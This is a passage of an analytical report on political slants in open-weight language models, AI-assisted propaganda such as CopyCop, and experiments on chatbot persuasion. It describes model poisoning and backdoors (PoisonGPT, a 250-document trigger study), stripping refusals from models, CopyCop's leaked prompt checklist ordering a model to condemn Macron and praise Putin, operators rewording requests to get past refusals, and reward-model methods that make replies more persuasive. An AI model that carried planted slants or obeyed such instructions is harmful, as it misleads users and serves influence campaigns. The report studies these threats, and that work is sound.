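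Kamińska and Klynina call this a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", but MamayLM, which was also made for Ukraine, did almost as well as Saiga. The results fit the simpler conclusion that one Ukrainian model, Lapa, handled these questions badly. The researchers suspect that Lapa's training examples contained little political history and little Russian, though they didn't have the examples to check. Nothing suggests that Lapa's makers wanted these answers.

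The answer format also mattered, as MamayLM's lead over the average disappeared when the researchers asked for a short conversational reply in Russian. Few users ask a chatbot to divide 100% between two versions of history, so the percentages show how models differ better than they show what a user would see. On Crimea, all four models assigned 75% to the accurate position in Russian, perhaps because the annexation is so well documented in international law. A Ukrainian news site choosing between these models would learn more by asking them questions in Russian than by checking which country each was made for.

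### What an intermediary adds

Anyone can alter an open-weight model and upload it again. In the first well-known demonstration, in 2023, the French company Mithril Security changed a model called GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, and left its other answers almost untouched. Mithril uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of the original developer, EleutherAI. The altered model, which Mithril called PoisonGPT, scored nearly the same as the original on a standard test. The change was clearly deliberate, because Mithril announced it. The company wanted to warn people and to promote its own product for tracing models, so PoisonGPT shows that covert changes are possible but not that political actors make them.

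Most of the slanted derivatives that researchers have found seem more likely to have inherited their slant from the base model than to have been given it deliberately. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a grant from Japan's economy ministry. When Colville and colleagues asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it answered in Chinese, presented the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials and, in one reply, wrote that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It also identified itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud. A publicly funded Japanese company has no obvious reason to want its model to respond in these ways.

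Other developers who modify models seem to have added their own slant. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek's V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff, offers advice in line with Islamic law. Asked in Malay about supporting democracy in Taiwan, it presented China's claim to the island as part of an Islamic perspective. The religious outlook is deliberate and advertised, but it is unclear whether anyone planned to combine it with Beijing's position. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 discussed abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but called the same information unreliable when asked in Arabic. That slant can't have come directly from China. Someone may have trained it in, or it may reflect Arabic-language media coverage of the subject.

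An intermediary may need very little material to plant a behaviour in a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models didn't need more. DFRLab cites this as a reason to fear propaganda in training data. But the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, which is much simpler than arguing one side of a political question. The 6,400 documents in Waight and colleagues' experiment are a better guide to how many a political slant might require, and a government with a news agency could easily produce that many.

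A model may also pick up a slant by training on text another model wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model could acquire another's preferences, such as a fondness for owls, even when it trained only on lists of numbers the other had produced. This happened when both models had the same starting point, but generally not otherwise.

The one direct test of Chinese political slants found no such transfer. The American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning China. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that DeepSeek's model found no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described "internment-type facilities". The test covered only one pair of models, and CTGT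 sells models made this way, although it says the models it ships to customers don't use Chinese ones. CTGT also designed the new model for financial reasoning, so if most of the training text was about option pricing, it may have contained little politics to pass on.

### How much survives later tuning

The best-known attempt to remove a slant is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published R1. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company then trained R1 on about 40,000 prompts on these topics, in several languages, paired with factual answers. It reported that the new version answered sensitive questions fully on a test of more than 1,000 examples and was as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity made the change openly, stating its aim and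 naming the model after the year of American independence.

Outside researchers found that the correction mostly held. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 for topics it would refuse to discuss. They found no refusals in line with the Chinese government's positions at full precision, but some came back in a copy whose weights had been rounded to fewer bits. Perplexity's training had apparently hidden some of the old behaviour without removing it. People who run models at home usually round the weights to save memory, so they are the most likely to encounter these refusals.

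Refusals are also easier to remove than the slant. After R1's release, several developers published "abliterated" versions, modified to stop refusing. Colville and colleagues report that these still framed their answers in the Chinese government's favour. Such a model might discuss Xinjiang at length but give most of the space to official denials. None of the retraining attempts the researchers examined removed the slant completely. NurAI gave a balanced reply in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", but when the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

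These tests were qualitative, usually with three attempts per question, and they show that a slant can return but not how often. Ozerov's larger test had more encouraging results. Some modified versions of Qwen were less favourable to China than the original and endorsed official positions less often, though the original's slant still surfaced at times.

These results suggest that tuning can remove most refusals and reduce a slant, and that what remains tends to appear where the modifier didn't look, such as in another language or a compressed copy. Most people who build on Qwen never tune it for this purpose. A company that tunes it to answer questions about tenancy law has no reason to collect examples about Xinjiang, or to check what the model tells a tenant from Urumqi who asks about the region.

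### Whether outsiders can find and correct a slant

Defenders of open release reply that others can at least find and fix a slant in published weights. R1 1776 supports their argument, because Perplexity could modify DeepSeek's model without needing permission, and researchers could then test the result without asking Perplexity. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B's answers to political questions in Chinese and published a version without it. However, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that no third party had repeated the measurements by 1 November. Interpretic has an interest in the result because it publishes modified Qwen models.

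Testing a model only through its developer's website can also miss slants in the downloadable version. When Colville and colleagues ran Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face without internet access, it gave the Chinese government's account of Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. On Moonshot's international website, where the same model could search the web, it gave balanced answers on the same subjects and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. When asked about Xinjiang, the website began an answer based on international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

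But finding a slant doesn't correct it for the people already using the model. Qwen2.5 remained one of the most popular bases for new models well after Alibaba had replaced it, and each product built on it has to be corrected separately. Corrections also depend on what the corrector chooses to look for. Early tests of DeepSeek concentrated on the Tiananmen Square massacre. Qwen2.5 answers freely about the massacre but follows the official line on Tibet, so the same tests would miss that slant. Whoever corrects a model also decides what counts as neutral, so its users then rely on that company's judgement instead of the original developer's.

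The developer of a hosted model can correct a political slant for every user at once, which is impossible with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began replying to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change for all users within hours.

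The same central control had let one edit reach every user. People noticed because the replies were public and absurdly out of place. If the instruction had only made Grok's answers about South Africa a little more one-sided, outsiders would have had no file to compare with an earlier copy. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions after the episode, but people who read them cannot confirm that they are complete.

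By xAI's own account, the change to Grok was deliberate, which makes it better evidence of intent than almost any slant found in a downloaded model. But xAI didn't publicly name the person who made the change or explain why they made it, and outsiders had no way to find out. Outsiders could freely examine R1's weights, but they couldn't determine from them whether DeepSeek was trying to persuade foreigners or only to satisfy a regulator in Beijing.

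## Self-hosted models in covert influence campaigns

The best-documented propaganda campaign to use open-weight models is Russian. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a network of fake news websites whose operators very likely ran uncensored derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. Insikt Group, the research division of the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, calls the network CopyCop, while other researchers call the wider operation Storm-1516. CopyCop's operator has discussed his aims in public, whereas with Qwen and DeepSeek outsiders had to guess whether anyone meant to persuade foreigners.

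### What the network published

Insikt Group attributes the websites to John Mark Dougan, a US citizen living in Moscow. It believes that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise very likely support him. In 2025 it found at least 200 new sites, besides 94 that had targeted Germany's February election, and put the year's total at over 300. That total overstates the number of separate outlets because some sites are mirrors, which repeat another site's content at a second address. More than 30 of the about 140 French addresses on Insikt Group's list are mirrors.

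Most of the sites pose as local newspapers in the United States, France or Canada. Others imitate political parties, and one group poses as a fact-checking organisation that publishes in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, among other languages. Most of the content is real news rewritten by a language model, which makes a site look like a working newspaper. The operators mix in fabricated "investigations" based on forged documents, deepfake videos or invented whistleblowers. One claimed that Armenia's prime minister had used French aid money to buy a villa in Marseille.

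Insikt Group thinks that the think tank, and sometimes Dougan, prepared these targeted stories, so the language model seems to have written mostly the background material. Of the 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

### How strong the evidence is

AI almost certainly wrote many of the articles, because the operators published the model's remarks along with the text. In February 2025, one site published a paragraph explaining that the model could not visit websites and would rely on knowledge that ended in January 2023. A story about a supposed Russian plan to retaliate against Ukraine ended with a note that the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. Another page included a request for the operator to explain a confusing source text.

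The evidence that the operators hosted the model themselves is circumstantial but fairly strong. Dougan told French television in June 2025 that he did not rely on commercial services, and the footage showed a script that called software for running models locally. In March 2025, a web address linked to him displayed the login page of a chat program often used with self-hosted models. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the network used its own servers. Dougan might have been boasting, since he enjoys provoking researchers and seems to have set up a parody of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. But the login page and the newspaper's reporting don't depend on his claims. Insikt Group rates self-hosting as "very likely", which means a probability of 80% to 95% in the US intelligence vocabulary it follows.

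It is less clear which model they used. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Insikt Group then named the two most popular uncensored derivatives of the 8-billion-parameter version as likely candidates. Dougan's remark is moderate evidence for the Llama family, but the derivatives' popularity is only weak evidence that this operator chose either one. The January 2023 date is also close to, but doesn't match, the March 2023 cutoff that Insikt Group gives for the underlying model, although models often get their own cutoff wrong.

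Insikt Group cites the *Washington Post* and the US Treasury for the claim that the GRU paid for the servers, and adds no evidence of its own about the payments. Both sources are credible, but the American government has an interest in exposing Russian operations, so their reports don't prove the funding.

Dougan also told the round table that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them. His recorded words are strong evidence that he wanted to do this, but they don't show that TASS agreed or that he ever trained such a model.

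Insikt Group suspects that local models caused some of the printed errors, because modifying a model to stop refusing can make it worse at following instructions. The operators seem to have had trouble getting text in the format their publishing software needed. This is plausible for a model of 8 billion parameters. But anyone who read the pages before publication would have deleted the stray remarks, so the errors are at least as strong evidence that nobody edited the pages.

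### The instructions left in the articles

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied the network's French output in much more detail. They collected 2,646 articles published on 84 sites between December 2024 and December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 French news sources. The press group SIPA Ouest-France supplied the human-written articles, and some of its staff were co-authors. The group had a stake in the results because the campaign had impersonated its newspaper, *Ouest-France*. However, the team published the propaganda articles, so others can check its analysis.

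The researchers had a language model search the articles for traces of instructions and found them on 50 of the 84 sites:

- **Comments on the task:** 115 articles contained remarks such as a note that the original did not mention President Macron.
- **Personas:** 81 articles, mostly on one site, adopted an identity, usually that of an expert with over 30 years of experience.
- **Stray English:** 42 articles contained English text, ranging from full summaries to hybrids such as "Toutef however".

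Together these make up 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. The counts are approximate because the team did not check the model's findings against human judgements. Stray English is the weakest sign. One example was an invitation to subscribe by email, which could have come from a website template.

One article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein ended with a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its compliance with each instruction. In summary, the instructions were to:

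1. extract the article from the source page;
2. rewrite it in French;
3. change the wording but keep the substance and the people involved;
4. remove references to other media;
5. condemn Macron;
6. condemn Ukraine's President Zelensky;
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership;
8. focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentioned them;
9. portray Putin positively;
10. leave out anyone the source didn't mention.

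The model wrote next to the eighth point that it had subtly included some economic criticism even though the source did not discuss the French economy.

The checklist shows that a written instruction gave this article its slant. A model successfully tuned on TASS articles would hardly need to be told to praise Putin, so Dougan had probably not carried out his plan, or it had not worked well enough. Open weights were still useful to him because he could choose a version that didn't refuse such requests, and no provider could read his prompts.

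The full checklist appeared in only one article, but the other articles are consistent with it. About 11% of sentences in the CopyCop articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, as expected from an instruction to remove other media. The CopyCop articles were also vaguer and more subjective, and they became more negative towards the end. One accused Macron's government of worsening an economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

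The leaked instructions are much better evidence that AI was involved than these differences, which don't prove it alone because human propagandists also quote fewer sources than journalists and recycle their work. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of AI writing with the effect of propaganda.

### Testing which model wrote the articles

Icard and colleagues also tested Insikt Group's claim about Llama 3. Their method relies on an earlier finding that language models, when asked to rewrite a text, change AI-written text less than human-written text. They measured the similarity between each original and its rewrite as:

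similarity = 1 − d/L

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. If a rewrite of a 1,000-character article stays the same length and takes 300 changes, the similarity is 0.7.

Seven models each rewrote the articles using seven different prompts. The three suspected models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the two uncensored derivatives, changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles, as predicted. However, so did two models that nobody had suspected, Mistral 7B and its derivative Zephyr, and Mistral showed the largest difference of all. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

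The result is consistent with CopyCop using Llama 3 but doesn't rule out other models. CopyCop may also have used Mistral models, or the two families may write similarly. The overall difference between the two collections was also small, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores, and part of it may come from the contrast between newspaper prose and propaganda. Every model tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the test could have missed a larger one that wrote some of the articles.

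### What AI changed for propagandists

In 2023, DCWeekly, an earlier site in the same network, began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after the change. With GPT-3, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

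The operators therefore gained volume and breadth without an obvious loss of persuasiveness. The study can't rule out other reasons for the expansion, such as extra money or staff. GPT-3 was a hosted model, so the network did not need open weights to gain these benefits.

Musser predicted savings of this kind in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), which modelled the cost of writing propaganda with and without AI. The main cost is the time people spend writing posts or checking drafts. Suppose that a worker can check k drafts in the time it takes to write one post, and that a share p of the drafts is usable. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the saving is:

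saving = 1 − 1/(k·p)

If k is 4, the propagandist breaks even when a quarter of the drafts are usable and saves 69% when 80% are. These example values give results close to Musser's estimates that a model's output needed to be usable only about 25% of the time to save money, and that a very reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. Musser also found that monitoring hosted models would do little to raise propagandists' costs if they could switch to open ones. Training their own model was unlikely to pay off even for states that ran many campaigns, but they could avoid that expense by using Llama 3, which was released the following year.

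Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small models running on ordinary consumer hardware could produce coherent political messages in the voices of invented people. The description of the persona affected the messages more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer opposing arguments, they kept more closely to their assigned ideology and produced extreme content more often. The experiment shows that one person could produce such messages, but because Olejnik scored them automatically, it does not show that real readers would believe or share them.

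### Operations that used hosted models

Many propagandists still use hosted models, even though the provider can read their requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. The company rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's content spreads. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Four it reaches the mainstream media, in Category Five prominent people amplify it, and in Category Six it leads to a policy response or calls for violence.

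| Operator and target | Work done with Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operative, Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents | Four |
| French advertising agency, several countries | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish technology company, Malaysia | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| People working for Russian state media, several regions | Articles and broadcast text | Not given |
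| Three Iranian state bodies, Iran and abroad | Campaign plans, invented personas and posts | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh, rural voters | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Iranian opposition group in exile, Iranians | Impersonation of an activist in live chats | Two |
| One person in Kenya, Kenyans | Batches of 50 posts in the voice of ordinary citizens | One |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, UN and European bodies | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Three |

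Anthropic banned the accounts, but not always quickly. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. The French agency's sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and one of the people working for Russian state media used Claude to spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election that month.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America that claimed to study the Indian diaspora. Its local employees apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation.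 The Iranian operators got nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen real outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

Anthropic and OpenAI both linked a Russian operation to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's propaganda work. Anthropic connected it to the radio campaign in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI found signs of it in Latin America. Politology apparently used their models, even though it was experienced and had a strong reason to avoid American companies.

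### Why operators stay with hosted models

The companies can see what operators do but usually not why they chose a hosted model. One likely reason is that much of the work is harder than rewriting a news article. The Turkish company used Claude to build software that targeted voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies and managed fake accounts. The best open-weight models can do much of this programming, but they need an expensive server, while a hosted model needs only an account.

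Losing that account may not deter an operator much. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects that operator to try again. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, and Anthropic's service is blocked in Iran, but operators in both countries got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Refusals didn't always stop operators either. In the Central African Republic campaign, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The Turkish company responded to refusals by proposing milder wording for the same work. An operator who can usually get around refusals this way has less need for an uncensored model.

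Hosted models still carry a risk of exposure. Anthropic publicly named the French and Turkish companies, which could lose clients as a result. Dougan gave another reason for leaving hosted models when he complained about the Western bias of existing models. Musser's calculation suggests that operators could switch cheaply if monitoring became a serious obstacle, so those who haven't switched probably don't yet consider it one.

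### What providers miss

A provider can count only the customers it catches on its own service, so nine operations on Claude and one well-documented case of self-hosting don't mean that hosted models are nine times as popular as self-hosted ones.

Providers sometimes see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages. The operator in Bangladesh wrote image prompts with Claude, which couldn't generate images, and probably used another model to make the pictures. In the Latin American campaign, OpenAI mostly saw internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It usually didn't see the operators create material for the public. The research centre's employees seem to have written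 much of its published work themselves, so this gap isn't evidence that they used a local model.

Researchers learned about CopyCop's local models because Dougan gave interviews and nobody proofread the websites. An operator who kept quiet and proofread carefully would leave neither clue.

However, self-hosting hid only the writing of the articles. Insikt Group connected the sites through shared servers, domain names registered in batches and at least 43 throwaway email addresses, all of which would have been there whichever model the campaign used. A campaign that posts a few comments from unconnected accounts would leave far fewer clues.

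### Reaching an audience

AI makes text easy to produce, but a campaign still has to get people to read it. Like CopyCop, the French agency's network had dozens of fake news sites, invented journalists and real articles rewritten with a political slant. It used a leading hosted model and published in about 20 languages, yet most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement.

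CopyCop did better, probably with a much weaker model. Insikt Group says CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale and have reached Category Five. This rating is Insikt Group's own and describes how stories spread, not how many people read them, and Insikt Group gives no readership figures for the sites. The rating also covers the whole operation, including deepfakes and forged documents, so it can't show that the AI-written articles attracted the attention.

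Distribution seems to explain the difference. Pro-Russian influencers with existing followers spread CopyCop's stories, and other propaganda networks republished them. The sites also cited each other. In June 2025, a fake Armenian green party's website accused a French nuclear company of planning to bury waste in a national park. It credited "French media reports", but the source was an article published two days earlier on another CopyCop site.

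Operations that used hosted models show the same pattern. The Russian radio campaign received its Category Four rating because a real station broadcast the material every day. The Iranian campaign's batches of social media comments drew few likes or replies, but one of the outlets that accepted its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. That number is only an upper limit on the potential audience. OpenAI gave the Latin American operation a Category Five rating, the first it had given. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, although its operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work.

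Other campaigns that OpenAI caught in 2026 had less success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that reached relatively small audiences while promoting a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China, neither of which appeared to shift public opinion. These judgements are rough, because a company that bans an account can't survey the people who saw its posts.

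A local model would have let the French agency avoid Anthropic's ban, but it wouldn't have helped the agency attract readers. It is more useful to an organisation that already has an audience, such as a radio station or a group of popular influencers, and wants to supply it with more material in more languages without a provider monitoring its use.

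## How far tuned models change people's opinions

An article or a chatbot can reach many people without changing their minds, so researchers measure changes of opinion with randomised experiments in which some people talk to a persuasive model and others don't. In the largest of these, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people's views by an average of nine points on a 100-point scale. Another chatbot slipped political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks, but its users' views barely changed.

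### One persuasive conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, worked with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100. A model then argued for a position that the researchers had chosen, in a conversation of two to ten turns, and the participants rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns, although people could stop after two and receive the same fee. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers calculated:

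effect = average agreement after the conversation − average agreement in the control group

If the control group averages 50 and the people who talked to the model average 59, the effect is nine points. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, and among people who initially disagreed with the model's position it was 15.2.

Talking to a model changed people's views more than reading its text. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. Fake news sites such as CopyCop's publish text that readers can't reply to, so results from conversations probably overstate how much those articles persuade people. The effect of talking to GPT-4o also faded, with 36% to 42% of it remaining a month later.

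The table shows how many points various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (open-weight Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.59 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
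| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open-weight Llama models) | 0.26 (not significant) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed in their later training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was twice the gain from a tenfold increase in training computation. This suggests that a model doesn't have to be enormous to be persuasive. Few organisations can afford ten times as much computation, but anyone with a model's weights can change its instructions or train it further.

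### Choosing among twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways of making open-weight models more persuasive, using Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The simpler method was to fine-tune each model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. People can train the smaller model this way at home, but the method produced no significant gain in persuasiveness.

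The more successful method left the weights alone and used a second model, called a reward model, to choose what Llama said:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations. Given a conversation up to some point, this reward model predicted how far the person's opinion would move.
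3. At each turn of a new conversation, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored every reply, and the software sent the one with the highest score.
5. The participant answered, and the process started again from step 3.

Choosing replies in this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about six points to about nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

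A simple formula helps to explain the gain. Suppose that the persuasiveness of Llama's possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and that the reward model's scores have a correlation of *r* with the replies' real persuasiveness. The average gain from choosing the top-scoring reply out of 12 is then:

gain per turn ≈ 1.63 · r · s

The number 1.63 is the average of the largest of 12 random draws from a standard bell curve. If *s* is one point and *r* is 0.4, each turn gains about 0.65 points. The researchers used 20 replies in a later experiment, which raises 1.63 to 1.87 and the gain by only about 15%. The formula also gives a smaller gain when a model's replies vary less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small gain on commercial models, whose training may make their replies more alike.

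The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had tuned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the result does not show that a system running wholly on local hardware can match a leading commercial model. A propagandist who copied the method exactly would have to send every conversation to OpenAI, which could read it and close the account. A reward model built from open weights would avoid this, but it might predict opinion change less well, and its maker would need thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion to train it.

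GPT-4o also improved. The March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76 points in a later experiment, well above Llama's nine. But Hackenburg and colleagues consider the gain they measured a likely lower bound. All 12 replies followed the same persuasion strategy, and a reward model that could choose between strategies might do better. Open-weight models have become far more capable since Llama 3.1, so a fully local persuasive system seems plausible by now, but this experiment didn't test one.

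### Tailoring arguments to the person

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a model's arguments to each participant added 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). They were testing a common fear, that a model could use personal data to find the argument most likely to work on each voter. They put the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it into the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information, and gave the information to the reward model. The last two methods also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment.

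One possible reason is that an untailored model also learns about the person as they talk. If someone says they oppose a new housing estate because of traffic, the model can answer that objection without a profile. Tailoring may help more when the model can send only one message. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Neither study used anything like an adapter trained on years of someone's letters, so the small effect applies to profiles built from survey answers.

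### More claims and less accuracy

The most persuasive instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which had an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, worked worse than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

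Many of these claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Reward-model selection also lowered Llama's accuracy by about two percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Those models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

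The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that makes many claims probably just makes more mistakes. A slanted model could therefore persuade people with accurate facts that all favour one side, leaving a fact-checker with nothing to correct.

### Compared with campaign advertisements

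*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and used seven commercial models, none of them open-weight. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points on average, while watching an advertisement raised it by 13.5. Chatbots shifted the views of 13.6% of people on the minimum wage, and an advertisement shifted those of about 5.9%. The minimum wage comparison is less direct because the advertisement failed to display, so the researchers adapted its figure from an earlier experiment.

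The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation in that experiment had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. In real life, a campaign can show an advertisement to someone who is waiting for a football match to resume, but that person has to choose to talk to a chatbot.

Even the advertisements had a surprisingly large effect. For comparison, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved people's choice of candidate by only 0.7 percentage points. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because opinions on a policy are easier to move than votes. A survey that asks for an opinion immediately after a message is also likely to record a larger change than a campaign would achieve.

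Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use facts had no overall advantage. It helped Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. A propagandist therefore can't assume that a technique that worked on one model will work on another, and would have to test it on people.

### Slants that users don't know about

The chatbots in these experiments argued for one side throughout, which an attentive participant could notice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a less obvious kind of influence in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They told 299 American Democrats and Republicans only that the tasks would involve using an AI model. The model was an older version of GPT-3.5. The researchers' software added hidden text to each message before it reached the model, which made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

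In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between four public services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and revised it. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as the safety of citizens or a fairer society.

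The other task concerned obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Participants mostly used the model like a search engine, asking what the topic was. The conservative model reduced support for liberal-backed policies among participants from both parties. The liberal model raised support for those policies no more than the neutral model, which also moved people to the left.

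Slightly more than half of the people given a slanted model noticed the slant, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice. However, the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately after people used the model.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the effects of deliberate slants with those of the slants that models have anyway. They selected models that leaned left or right on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes, and had 1,523 Americans discuss a proposal with them for three minutes. Participants didn't know which model they had or which way it leaned. The researchers told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic. The models told to argue moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points more than the others did. The models told only to stay on topic had no detectable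 effect (−0.2 points), and the data ruled out an effect as large as the minimum that the researchers had set beforehand as meaningful.

This is reassuring about the mild political lean most models pick up in training, but less so about a model that repeats a government's official position whenever someone asks about Xinjiang, because such a model behaves more like an instructed one. A three-minute conversation also can't show how a hundred of them would affect someone's opinions.

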